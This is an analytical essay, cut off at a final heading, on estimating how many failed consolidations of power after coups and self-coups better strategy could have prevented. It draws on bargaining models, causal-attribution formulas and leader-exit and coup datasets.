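# Estimating what share of failed consolidations better strategy could have prevented

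## Why new rulers fall through mistakes or through promises nobody can enforce

A ruler who has seized office, or broken the legal limits on an office already held, consolidates power by making sure nobody can take it away. After a takeover, officers still command their own troops, party bosses still have their own followers, and the people who helped expect a reward. Some rulers bring all of them under control and stay for decades, but many others lose power within a few years.

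A failed consolidation occurs when a ruler takes power, or tries to escape the limits on it, and then loses office against their will within a stated period. This period, the observation window, is five years unless stated otherwise. A new ruler may come to power through a coup, the forced removal of a ruler by insiders, and may lose power the same way. Other cases begin with a self-coup, in which a sitting leader unconstitutionally tries to take more power or stay longer.

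If most new rulers who failed to consolidate power fell because they blundered, for example by dismissing a general at the wrong moment or mistaking a nervous ally for a loyal one, then a skilled adviser could have saved many of them, and there is good reason to worry about AI systems advising would-be autocrats. If most fell because nobody could believe their promises, however good their strategy, even a brilliant adviser would have changed little. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the preventable share, meaning the share of all failed consolidations that would not have happened within the window had the ruler chosen the best feasible course. Estimating it requires a clear distinction between the two ways of falling.

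### Sharing power with no one to enforce the deal

The political scientist Milan Svolik opens *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* by asking what Bashar al-Asad should have done to stay in office. Asad trained as an eye doctor and became president of Syria in July 2000 only because his older brother, the intended heir, had died in a car accident. Svolik admits that political scientists could advise a candidate in a democracy but have little to tell Asad, because their knowledge of dictatorships is fragmentary.

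His own account starts from two facts about dictatorships. No independent authority can enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and the people who do the repressing, and violence is always available as the last way to settle a dispute. A dictator who cheats his defence minister does not end up in court, as a cheating business partner might. Boix and Svolik explain why in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. A court strong enough to hold the dictator and his allies to their bargain would limit the powers they want to monopolise.

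This would matter less if dictators could govern alone, but few control enough resources to do so. They depend on a ruling coalition, the people whose support they need to stay in power, such as officers, party leaders and security chiefs. These insiders are also the main danger, since they carried out more than two-thirds of the forced removals Svolik could classify.

The dictator wants more power and is well placed to take it from his allies, whose only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. A rebellion can fail, though, so allies hesitate to risk one over a small encroachment. Svolik calls the ruler a contested autocrat as long as this threat restrains him. If several encroachments succeed in a row, the allies lose the means to stop the next one and he becomes an established autocrat. Established autocrats seldom fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign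 army overthrew Saddam Hussein. Svolik, who had modelled both outcomes earlier in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), considers it possible but unlikely that a contested autocrat will become an established one. Most new rulers begin as contested autocrats, and their allies know that repeated encroachments can leave them unable to resist.

That knowledge makes the ruler's promises hard to believe. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, points out that a leader needs many supporters to beat his rivals but fewer once he has beaten them, so he has a strong reason to break his promises. Supporters who foresee this hold back, and a leader whom nobody can punish will recruit only limited support. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, describes the same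 problem as a short game. A potential rival decides whether to conspire or work within the regime, and the dictator then decides whether to share any spoils with him. A rival who chose loyalty has no force behind him, so the dictator does best by giving him nothing. The rival can foresee this, so he has a reason to conspire from the start.

Being the strongest can make a new ruler more likely to fall. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which four politicians hold power in the amounts 3, 4, 5 and 10. Any group that outweighs the others can expel them. The strongest man outweighs any two of his colleagues together, so he would then expel any pair who joined him. Even if he promised to spare them, nobody could enforce the promise. The three weaker politicians, who have 12 between them, therefore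 expel him. Acemoglu and colleagues liken the case to the fall of Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, after Stalin's death.

### What makes a choice a mistake

Gehlbach and colleagues found that different models of dictatorship share two themes: some people know things that others don't, and people cannot bind themselves to keep promises. Many blunders come from missing knowledge, though "blunder" should mean more than a choice that turned out badly.

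*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) examines how autocrats' errors contributed to transitions to democracy. It defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another feasible choice, given the real odds rather than the ruler's beliefs about them. A ruler makes a mistake of information when his beliefs are wrong or imprecise, even if he reasons perfectly from them. For example, he may trust his guards, unaware that a rival has bribed them. He makes a mistake of calculation when he has the facts right but still picks the worse option. A choice can be a mistake even when every option is bad, as long as another is less bad.

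A ruler did not make a mistake if he took the gamble with the best expected payoff and lost through bad luck, or if he chose the lesser evil.

A commitment problem arises when a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side will later be able to break it and nothing can stop them. If such a problem brings down a ruler who had no feasible way to solve it, his removal is a commitment failure.

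### A ruler and a general

This example uses invented figures to show how the two kinds of fall work. Holding power yields an income of 100 a year for five years, 500 in all. A fight costs each side 20, and the winner takes all the remaining income. A general could stage a coup today with a 0.5 chance of success. By next year the ruler will have reorganised the army, cutting that chance to 0.1.

A coup today is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20 = 230 to the general. It leaves the ruler with 230 as well, so together they expect 460 of a possible 500. An even split of 250 each would leave both better off.

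The ruler and the general can't reach such a deal. The ruler has at most 100 to hand over this year, so the rest must come out of later years, when the general's threat has shrunk. A coup next year would be worth only 0.1 × 400 − 20 = 20 to the general, so a ruler who sets the terms will pay him only that. The general therefore compares 100 now plus 20 later with the 230 he expects from striking, and he strikes. Tougher bargaining would not save the deal. The ruler could fight next year and expect 0.9 × 400 − 20 = 340, so he will never settle for less than 340 of the remaining 400. The general could then get at most 60 next year, or 160 with this year's payment, which is still well short of 230. The ruler could promise to leave the army alone, but nobody could enforce that promise either.

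Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. He showed that a bargain must fail when the expected rise in what one side can secure by force exceeds the surplus, the amount the two would save by not fighting. This holds even when both sides know all the facts, as they do in this example. The ruler can secure 230 this year and 340 next year, a rise of 110, while the surplus is 40. A slower shift would leave room for a deal. If the reorganisation cut the general's chance only to 0.4, he could count on 100 now and 140 later, which is better for him than a coup.

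If the general's chance of winning instead stays at 0.5 every year, and nothing else changes, a coup is worth 230 to him this year and 50 less each year after that, down to 30 in the fifth. The ruler can buy him off with 50 a year for four years and 30 in the fifth. These payments are credible because a ruler who skipped one would face the even fight he had been paying to avoid. The general gets 230 in total, and the ruler keeps 270 and his office.

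But this ruler believes that the general's chance is 0.1, so he calculates that a coup is worth only 0.1 × 500 − 20 = 30 to the general and offers him 30. The general knows his chance is one half and launches the coup. If the ruler falls, it is because he misjudged that chance, and an adviser who knew the mood of the army could have prevented it. The error lowers the ruler's expected income only from 270 to 230, but it raises his risk of losing office from zero to one half.

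A fall caused by a mistake looks the same from outside as one caused by promises nobody can enforce. If a new ruler makes a poor offer and a general overthrows him within the year, a historian who knows only this cannot tell which cause was responsible, because that depends on whether any offer would have worked.

A ruler can also make the best available choice and fall through bad luck. Suppose he cannot tell which kind of general he faces. Nine in ten generals have a steady 0.1 chance of winning a fight, and one in ten has a steady 0.5 chance. Offering 230 keeps the peace with either kind and leaves the ruler 270. Offering 30 leaves him 470 nine times out of ten and a fight worth 230 to him the tenth time. That averages 446, so the low offer is much better, but about one in twenty rulers who make it will lose power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the same trade-off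 between states, where the best offer usually carries some risk of war. Treisman, however, counts imprecise beliefs as a source of mistakes, so the same fall could look like a mistake if the ruler could have found out which kind of general he faced.

### Making the promise hold

A clever ruler might be able to fix commitment problems. Myerson thinks a leader does better by gathering his supporters in a court or council, where cheating one of them means losing the trust of all. He gives up some freedom but gains followers who believe him. Magaloni sees a similar use for a ruling party that controls appointments, because loyal members can then expect later promotion without relying on the dictator's word. If a new ruler can set up such arrangements, failing to do so could count as a mistake.

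It is doubtful that new rulers can often make their promises enforceable. Boix and Svolik find that councils and legislatures stabilise a dictatorship only while the ruler's allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon these institutions once the balance of power shifts far enough in their favour. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, describe a Catch-22 in which a promise to respect weak institutions is as weak as any other promise. They also note that parties founded by a sitting president tend to be his personal instrument, whereas a party that existed before the regime has a base of its own. This seriously limits a ruler in his first year, because he cannot quickly create the kind of party that could hold him to his word.

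The remaining option is to leave weapons in other hands, for instance by appointing a defence minister with real control over the troops. In the example, the general would keep his command and his 0.5 chance, which would turn the commitment problem into the solvable case. But Meng and colleagues observe that force which protects an ally's share can also overthrow the ruler. Paine (2024) adds in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* that the people who gain this force have their own commitment problem, because they cannot credibly promise not to use it. A ruler might therefore reasonably refuse such a bargain and still fall.

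### Cases that mix the two

Real removals are rarely as clear-cut as the example, partly because of secrecy. Boix and Svolik describe allies who cannot see how much there is to share and who suspect the dictator of cheating even when he pays in full. If they rebel on that suspicion, a lack of information has triggered the coup, but only because nobody could vouch for the ruler. Better information does not always prevent conflict, either. Powell's 2006 article deals with conflicts in which one side, as it learns more, becomes more certain that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. A general who discovered exactly what the ruler planned for the army might attempt a coup sooner.

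Purges mix mistakes and unenforceable promises in another way, because the ruler himself causes the shift in power that his allies fear. Goldring and Matthews, in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that dictators who came in by coup gain from purging the officers who helped them, since those officers have shown they are willing to overthrow a ruler. In Sudduth's (2016) model, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, the officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance later. If they are weak today and expect to recover, they will tolerate a purge as long as it leaves their later chance no lower than their present one. With a chance of 0.2 now and 0.4 later (again invented figures), the ruler can safely halve the later chance, but anything harsher provokes a coup. If the officers expect to be weaker later whatever the ruler does, they strike at once,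 like the general.

Sudduth argues that a successful coup opens such a safe period, because few people are willing to challenge the new ruler straight away. Her data on military purges under 438 leaders between 1969 and 2003 fit the idea that rulers use this period. Timing, which is a matter of skill, therefore matters more than the first version of the example allows. But this doesn't show how many fallen rulers had a safe period and wasted it.

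She also lists dismissals that went wrong. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and ousted him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, President Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998, and Mané and his supporters promptly rebelled. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 while the general was out of the country, and lost office within hours. Sharif may have misjudged how the army would react. Or he may have believed that Musharraf would move against him eventually and that this was his best chance to act, in which case the dismissal was a gamble, possibly a sound one.

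## Deciding what counts as preventable

Even if Sharif misjudged the army when he dismissed Musharraf, a better choice might not have kept him in office, because the army might have removed him soon afterwards anyway. A researcher therefore has to decide how much a better choice must improve a ruler's chances, what the ruler could have known at the time, and how long he must then stay in office for the fall to count as preventable. Depending on these decisions, the same five falls can yield a preventable share of 20% or 80%.

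### A formula for the preventable share

For each ruler who fell, let p be the chance of removal within the observation window given what he did, and let q be the chance under the best feasible course. Imagine 100 rulers in exactly the same position, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. Ninety of them fall. If all 100 had taken the best course, 80 would have fallen. Assuming that better strategy never brings down a ruler who would otherwise have survived, it saves 10 of the 90, or 11%. The preventable part of a fall is therefore

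(p − q)/p

and the preventable share is the average of this figure over all failed consolidations.

We divide by p, the original chance of removal, because the question is about rulers who have already fallen. Lowering that chance by 0.1 prevents 11% of falls when p is 0.9, but 50% when p is 0.2.

The probability that a fallen ruler would have kept power had he followed the best course is what statisticians call a probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define this as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both did occur. Here, the event is the ruler's removal and the suspected cause is his departure from the best course. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give the example of Alice, who took a drug for three years, developed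 diabetes and wants to know what would have happened without the drug. A patient deciding whether to start the drug is asking a different question, and the answers can differ.

### Five rulers and three ways of counting

The figures for these five fallen rulers are invented.

| Ruler | p | q | Preventable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |
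| D | 0.6 | 0.45 | 25% |
| E | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% |

If a researcher counts every fall in which a mistake raised the odds of removal, A, B, C and D qualify, and the preventable share is 80%. If the researcher counts only falls that were more likely than not preventable, C alone qualifies, and the share is 20%. The last column averages 26%, so better strategy would have been expected to save between one and two of the five.

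The easiest rule to apply is to count any mistake that raised the chance of removal, because the researcher only has to judge the direction of the effect. Treisman's count of autocrats' errors works roughly this way. But the rule treats a mistake that raised the chance from 0.89 to 0.9 the same as one that raised it from 0.3 to 0.9.

The "more likely than not" rule comes from the courts, which must decide one case at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. If the risk doubles, the probability of necessity is at least one half. Since p cannot exceed 1, no ruler whose q is above 0.5 can pass this test, however bad his strategy. If a ruler turned a 0.55 chance of falling into a certainty, the rule would still count his fall as not preventable.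 The rule can also overstate the preventable share. If all five rulers had p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, each fall would be 62.5% preventable, but the rule would put the share at 100%.

The average suits a question about a whole group because it includes the small chances that a threshold excludes. But it requires values for p and q, which nobody can observe.

Hospital researchers face the same problem when they review deaths. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four doctors read a summary of each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital and rate its preventability from 0 to 100. About 20% of the ratings were above zero, 2.6% were above 50, and the average was 5.7. The three rules give results in the same order as for the five rulers, but with a wider spread. The doctors also disagreed a great deal. The reliability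 of a single doctor's rating was 0.14, where 1 is perfect, and that of the average of four doctors' ratings was 0.68. Historians judging a coup will probably disagree at least as much as these doctors did after reading the same summaries.

### When better strategy backfires

The formula assumes that better strategy never causes a ruler to fall. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and it can easily fail for rulers. Giving defence ministers real control of the troops might reassure most of them but give one the means to stage a coup. Even if this were the best strategy available, it could bring down some rulers who would have survived without it.

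Without the assumption, Tian and Pearl show, (p − q)/p is only the lowest possible value. The highest is (1 − q)/p, or 100% if that is smaller. Of 100 rulers in D's position, 60 fall and 40 stay in office, while 45 would fall if all 100 took the best course. If those 45 are all among the 60, better strategy saves 15 of the 60, or 25%. If they instead include all 40 who stayed in office and only five of the 60, better strategy saves 55 of the 60, or 92%, but brings down the 40 who had survived. Ruler E had already taken the best course, so his figure stays at zero. The average for the five rulers lies between 26% and 48%.

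The lower figure is the sensible one for judging how much good advice helps. In both versions of D's case, 45 rulers fall instead of 60, a net reduction of 15. The higher figure matters to someone asking whether one particular ruler would have survived, and the records may not be enough to answer that even if p and q are exactly right.

Averages over dissimilar cases can be misleading. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a treatment lowers the overall risk of an outcome from 45% to 25%. Yet at least 60% of the treated people who suffered the outcome would have avoided it without the treatment, because the treatment harms one half of the population while greatly helping the other. A concession that protects most rulers may also ruin those with a certain kind of army, so p and q should describe each ruler's own circumstances as closely as possible. They must also describe the same ruler.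 If a researcher takes q from other rulers who played better, those rulers may simply have had weaker enemies, which is the main difficulty in estimating the share from groups.

### What the benchmark adviser knows

The value of q depends on who is choosing the best course. A researcher judges the ruler's choices against those of a benchmark adviser, an imagined person with stated knowledge and skill. This adviser might know only what the ruler knew, or also whatever the ruler could have found out at the time, or everything historians know now.

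The ruler in the earlier example could not tell which kind of general he faced. He offered 30, the general turned out to be strong, and the coup succeeded. An adviser who knew only what the ruler knew would also have recommended 30, because it had the better expected payoff, so by this standard the fall was not preventable. An adviser who could make inquiries might have learned from a friendly officer how strong the general was and recommended 230. With this general p was 0.5, and the higher offer would have cut the chance of a coup to zero, so by this standard the fall was wholly preventable. An adviser with hindsight would also have recommended 230, even if the only evidence of the general's strength was in a memoir that the general published 20 years later.

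Limiting the adviser to what the ruler knew isolates the value of clear reasoning and is fair to rulers who had no way of knowing better. But it leaves out much of an adviser's work, which includes gathering information. Letting the adviser make inquiries is closer to real advice, but the researcher must then judge what the ruler could have discovered and at what risk. For example, asking officers about a general's loyalty may alarm the general.

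Hindsight is the easiest standard to apply because the evidence is already in the archives, but it sets an upper limit that no real adviser could be expected to reach. Treisman's definition of a mistake is similar, since he holds that ignorance may excuse a mistake but doesn't make it any less of one. Even an adviser with hindsight must not know how luck turned out. Otherwise p would be 1 for every ruler who fell, and moving a cabinet meeting to another building on the day of the coup might count as the best course.

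Whether a failure counts as preventable also depends on the standard of skill used. Kobewka and colleagues asked whether care that peers would accept as standard would have saved the patient. An earlier American study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, which KFF Health News describes in *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, asked what "optimal care" could have achieved. Rulers could similarly be compared with a competent political operator or a perfect strategist, and comparing them with a perfect strategist will always make more falls look preventable.

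We can't clearly answer how many rulers would have survived had they made no mistakes, because the question doesn't specify how they would have avoided them. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that the share of a disease that could be prevented means little until someone names an intervention that would remove the risk and change nothing else. For example, ending obesity through diet and exercise would affect death rates differently from ending it through liposuction. Similarly, a ruler could avoid a mistake because he was calmer, had better spies, or listened to someone else, and each would change other things about his rule. Supposing that he follows the advice of an adviser with stated knowledge and skill at least specifies an intervention.

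### Prevented or only postponed

Whether a ruler's fall counts as preventable can depend on how long he must survive to count as having consolidated power. A ruler dismisses a general and falls 18 months after taking power. If he had kept the general, another faction would have removed him after four years. His fall was preventable with a three-year window but not with a five-year window, even though better strategy would have gained him two and a half years. With the same five-year window, the fall of a ruler who lost power in month 58 and could have lasted until month 62 counts as preventable, although better strategy would have gained him only four months.

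In epidemiology, Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some part, even if it only made the disease occur sooner. They imagine 24 cases of leukaemia over 20 years among soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. If the radiation made every case occur five years early, it contributed to all 24. But only the six cases from the final five years would otherwise have occurred after the period ended, so the excess fraction is 25%. If instead the radiation caused six cases outright and had nothing to do with the other 18, the excess fraction is also 25%. Comparing case counts therefore cannot distinguish the two situations, even with a perfect comparison group.

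The formula for rulers measures the excess fraction. Ruler A would probably have fallen within five years anyway, but his mistakes may have shortened his rule by two or three years. The 26% average therefore doesn't measure how many of the five rulers lost time in office through bad strategy.

Greenland and Robins add that for an outcome that is bound to happen, the excess fraction approaches zero as the period grows. Rabies once killed everyone who developed symptoms, yet it causes no excess deaths over 120 years, because all its victims would have died of something else by then. Losing power is not inevitable, since some rulers die in office. But if ruler C's chances of removal over ten years were 0.95 with his mistakes and 0.8 without them, the preventable part of his risk would drop from 67% to 16%.

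Estimates of preventable hospital deaths can vary greatly with the definition of preventable. Kobewka and colleagues classed 31 of their 480 deaths as possibly preventable, but only five of those 31 patients would probably have been alive three months later with error-free care, according to at least half of the doctors. In Hayward and Hofer's review of 111 deaths, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of them, and rated 6% as "probably or definitely" preventable. After correcting for disagreement among the doctors, the researchers estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for at least three months in good health with optimal care. Because of that correction, only part of the drop comes from excluding deaths that better care would merely have postponed.

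Rulers may differ from very sick patients here. If Svolik is right that established autocrats are seldom ousted by their inner circle, a ruler who survives the first few years because of good advice may then be safe for much longer. That is a reason to judge consolidation by a fixed window. Counting the years gained is better for someone worried about the harm a ruler can do while in power. A study could report both measures.

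### Saving the ruler or the regime

A regime may outlive a ruler who loses office. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in Egypt, his inner circle stayed in power under one of its members, Hosni Mubarak. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. That figure covers every kind of leadership change, including peaceful ones, so the proportion could be quite different for new rulers who were forced out.

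Keeping a ruler in power and preserving his regime can conflict. A ruling coalition that drops a reckless leader may be making an excellent move for the regime, but the leader's adviser is trying to prevent exactly that. p and q should refer to the ruler's own removal if the concern is what an adviser could do for one would-be autocrat, and to the regime if the concern is how long a country goes without democracy. In the second case, saving a ruler changes little if his colleagues would have governed the same way.

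Even when the aim is to save the ruler, the "best" strategy can mean the one most likely to keep him in office or the one with the highest expected payoff for him. The ruler who offered the general 30 accepted a one in twenty risk of losing power in exchange for a much higher expected income. By the payoff standard he made no mistake, so his fall was not preventable. If only survival counts, he should have paid 230, and his fall was entirely preventable. The payoff standard keeps the preventable share consistent with the definition of a mistake, while the survival standard gives a higher share and suits an adviser whose only instruction is to keep the client in office.

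### Why mistakes and structure can both be necessary

The percentage of failures due to mistakes and the percentage due to structure need not add up to 100. Structure means conditions the ruler could not change, such as officers who command their own troops.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components that produce a disease only in combination, so removing any component stops that combination from working. Treisman sees mistakes similarly, as a necessary part of a larger set of conditions that together bring about the outcome. A tactless dismissal may topple a ruler only if the dismissed general has loyal troops, and those troops may be harmless without the dismissal. In that case, either better judgement or an army less loyal to the general would have prevented the fall.

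Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease, 21 of them caused jointly by smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because the 21 joint cases are counted twice. The same overlap occurs with rulers. In a hypothetical set of 100 failed consolidations, 20 needed only a mistake, 30 needed only a structural weakness and 50 needed both. Better strategy would have prevented 70 of these failures, and a safer structure would have prevented 80.

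The shares of failures preventable by removing each cause can also add up to less than 100%. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) discusses people who acquire two complete sets of causes, so that removing one set still leaves them ill. Similarly, a ruler might provoke one conspiracy by his own clumsiness while an unrelated one, made possible by a structural weakness, is already under way. If either would have removed him within the window, eliminating only the mistake or only the structural weakness would not have saved him.

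Rothman and Greenland stress that the strength of a cause also depends on the prevalence of the other conditions it needs to produce its effect. An insult to the officer corps, for example, may make a consolidation fail only where officers can move troops on their own authority. A preventable share estimated from 1960s cases might therefore be wrong for the 2020s, even if rulers blundered equally often in both decades.

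The preventable share and the remainder, which is the falls that would have happened even under the best course, do add up to 100%. In the five-ruler example the remainder is 74%, but this is not the share of commitment failures. Some of those rulers would have lost a sound gamble, and others would have fallen to a foreign invasion or a popular uprising that no promise to a general could have stopped.

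## Listing the failures from leader-exit datasets

The preventable share is an average over all failed consolidations, so a researcher has to list them before judging any of them. Nobody seems to have published such a list. Political scientists have recorded how thousands of rulers gained and lost office, and others have catalogued coups and self-coups, but for different purposes and with different rules for what to include. For each case, the researcher needs the date a ruler seized power or broke the limits on it, the date he lost it, and some evidence that he lost it against his will.

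### Data on rulers

The broadest source is Archigos, which identifies the person who really held power in each independent state, whatever their official title (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, *Introducing Archigos*). It treats Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president in those years. Each record covers one spell in office and gives its dates, how the leader entered and left office, and what happened to the leader in the following year. An entry or exit is irregular if it broke the country's rules or conventions, usually through force or the threat of it. Of the 3,025 spells between 1875 and 2004, 549 began irregularly and 577 ended irregularly. Foreign states deposed another 72 leaders. The newest version on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page runs to 31 December 2015 and comes with almost 900 pages of case descriptions.

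Svolik looked only at authoritarian leaders. He counted 316 who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 after at least one day in office. His count leaves out natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
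| Removed by a popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassinated | 20 | 7% |
| Removed by foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders account for almost the same share in Archigos, although it also includes democracies. Its finer categories cover 501 leaders who lost office after 1918 through irregular removal or foreign force. Soldiers, other government members or rivals in an internal power struggle ousted 334 of them (67%).

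Not all of Svolik's 303 leaders count as failed consolidations. Some came to office by inheritance or party selection and never seized power. Others fell long after they had consolidated it, such as Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia, whom Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed in 1987 after about 30 years in power.

A better starting point is a dataset that links how each ruler entered power to how he left it. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, list 773 people who took control of a non-democratic government between 1950 and 2016 and kept it for at least a week. They count 108 who came in through coups that changed the regime, 95 through coups that only changed the person in charge, 27 through rebellions and four through protests. Those 234 are the clearest seizures of power. The other 539 include heirs, party nominees, 20 leaders whom foreign governments installed, and 88 whom a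 government chose during a crisis, as Egypt's did with Mubarak after Sadat's assassination.

The most recent dataset on rulers, described in *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), goes back much further, to 1789. It records whether a leader took office by force, separates deposition from assassination and death in battle, and flags uncertain exits. But it starts a new row whenever a leader moves to a different kind of office, so a prime minister who makes himself president can seem to have left power when he has only changed his title.

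Geddes, Wright and Frantz record regimes rather than leaders, with each regime's start and end dates, from 1946 to 2010. Their data help show whether a ruler's colleagues lost power with him, but cannot supply the list of fallen rulers.

### Lists of coups and self-coups

Other researchers start from the takeover. Jonathan Powell (not the Robert Powell of the bargaining models) and Thyne maintain a list of coup attempts since 1950. They include illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the executive, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, used this list to count 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded.

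The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* is much longer and the most up to date, listing 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The extra years cannot explain why it has nearly twice as many successful coups, so the definitions of a coup must differ. The Cline Center also keeps finding events it had missed. Two recent updates added 47 from a rival dataset, Colpus, and 66 from the rejected candidates for another list.

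The Colpus dataset, introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021), has the most useful detail for this purpose. It records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) uses a stricter definition that requires a substantial change in both leadership and policy, so a coup in which one general replaces another and keeps the same policies may not qualify.

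To find out how long the winner lasted, a researcher still has to match each successful coup to the person who took office and follow that person until they left it. That person may not be the coup's leader because, as Zhu notes, officers sometimes install someone else. The dataset in *Coup Leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) can help with this step for 1950 to 2020.

Self-coups need a separate search because datasets on rulers don't identify them. A president who wins an election and later shuts down parliament is still coded as having entered office regularly. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, compared eight international datasets, found that they differed considerably, and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only sudden and illegal power grabs. Zhu looked for leaders who stayed beyond their legal term and counted 106 attempts between 1945 and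 2020, 86 of them successful. Zhu has since extended the data to 2023. In Asia Times, John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped compile Colpus, reported 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. They left out Evo Morales's removal of term limits in Bolivia in 2017 because the courts had approved it.

Failed self-coups also belong on the list, since the ruler tried to escape the limits on his power. Chin and Wright found that more than four in five of 46 self-coups succeeded. Of the leaders who failed, only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than a year afterwards, and he had to agree to new elections in which he would not stand. These cases are therefore few, but nearly all are failed consolidations.

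### Half of those who came in irregularly went out the same way

Zhu reports that in Archigos data for 1945 to 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered irregularly (51%) also left irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who entered regularly (14.5%). The first rate is about 3.5 times the second. Goemans and colleagues similarly found, in their own data for 1875 to 2004, that irregular entrants were over three times as likely to lose power irregularly. Zhu's two groups account for 371 of the paper's 374 irregular exits. The other three leaders belong to neither group, perhaps because foreign states had installed them.

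The 51% figure is not the rate of failed consolidation. It has no time limit, so a ruler who seized power in 1970 and fell to a rebellion in 1995 counts the same as one who lasted a month. It also wrongly groups self-coup leaders with the presidents and prime ministers who took office by regular means.

### How the window changes the count

Published work on survival in office after a coup usually gives an average or a survival curve. Zhu found that leaders whom coups brought to power lasted 5.4 years on average, against 10.8 years for leaders who extended their rule by self-coup. A few very long reigns raise the 5.4-year average, so it doesn't show that most coup leaders lasted five years. In Archigos as a whole, the average spell is 1,523 days and the median is 729.

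Raw survival rates at one, three and five years after a coup would be ideal, but they don't seem to have been published. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) comes closest, using data on 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003 to estimate a leader's chance of avoiding irregular removal over each of those periods. Subtracting these estimates from one gives the chance of irregular removal. As an illustration only, the last column of the table applies Goemans's two rates for irregular entrants to the 234 clear seizures in Sudduth and Bell.

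| Years in office | Autocracy, regular entry | Autocracy, irregular entry | Mixed regime, irregular entry | Failures among 234 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 15% | 21 to 35 |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 25% | 36 to 58 |
| 5 | 14% | 21% | 33% | 49 to 78 |

Lengthening the window from one year to five more than doubles the number of failures, though over 40% of the five-year total still falls in the first year. In that year, an autocrat who came in irregularly is over three times as likely to be ousted as one who came in regularly. Among autocrats who survived their first three years, the difference disappears, and about 7% of each group lost power irregularly in the next two.

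These percentages are model estimates for a leader who stays at peace and is average in other respects. Goemans treats leaders who retire or lose an election as if the data on them ended at that point, so the percentages describe what would happen if forced removal were the only way to leave. Some coup leaders hand power back to civilians, so the real number of removals should be lower. On the other hand, his figures leave out most forced exits that followed legal procedure.

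The preventable share may also depend on the length of the window. Svolik suggests that short-lived leaders may be more vulnerable because they are inexperienced or because their hold on power is weaker. Good advice could make up for inexperience but might do little for a ruler whose position was hopeless from the start. If inexperience explains most falls in the first year, a short window will give a higher preventable share than a long one. If weakness explains most of them, a short window will give a lower share.

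A five-year window also shortens the list at the recent end. Archigos stops on 31 December 2015, so a researcher can follow a ruler for the full five years only if the ruler seized power by the end of 2010. Anyone who took over later and was still in office when the data stopped cannot yet be classified as a failure or a success.

Zhu counts a self-coup leader's survival time from the end of the leader's original legal term. Xi Jinping removed China's presidential term limits in 2018, but his survival time in Zhu's data begins in 2023. A leader who breaks the limits and falls before the legal term ends is therefore left out of the comparison. This probably makes self-coup leaders look safer than they are, including in Zhu's estimate that coup leaders face 2.4 times the risk of being ousted that self-coup leaders face. To match the definition of a failed consolidation, survival time should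 be counted from the day of the self-coup.

### Rulers the data miss or mislabel

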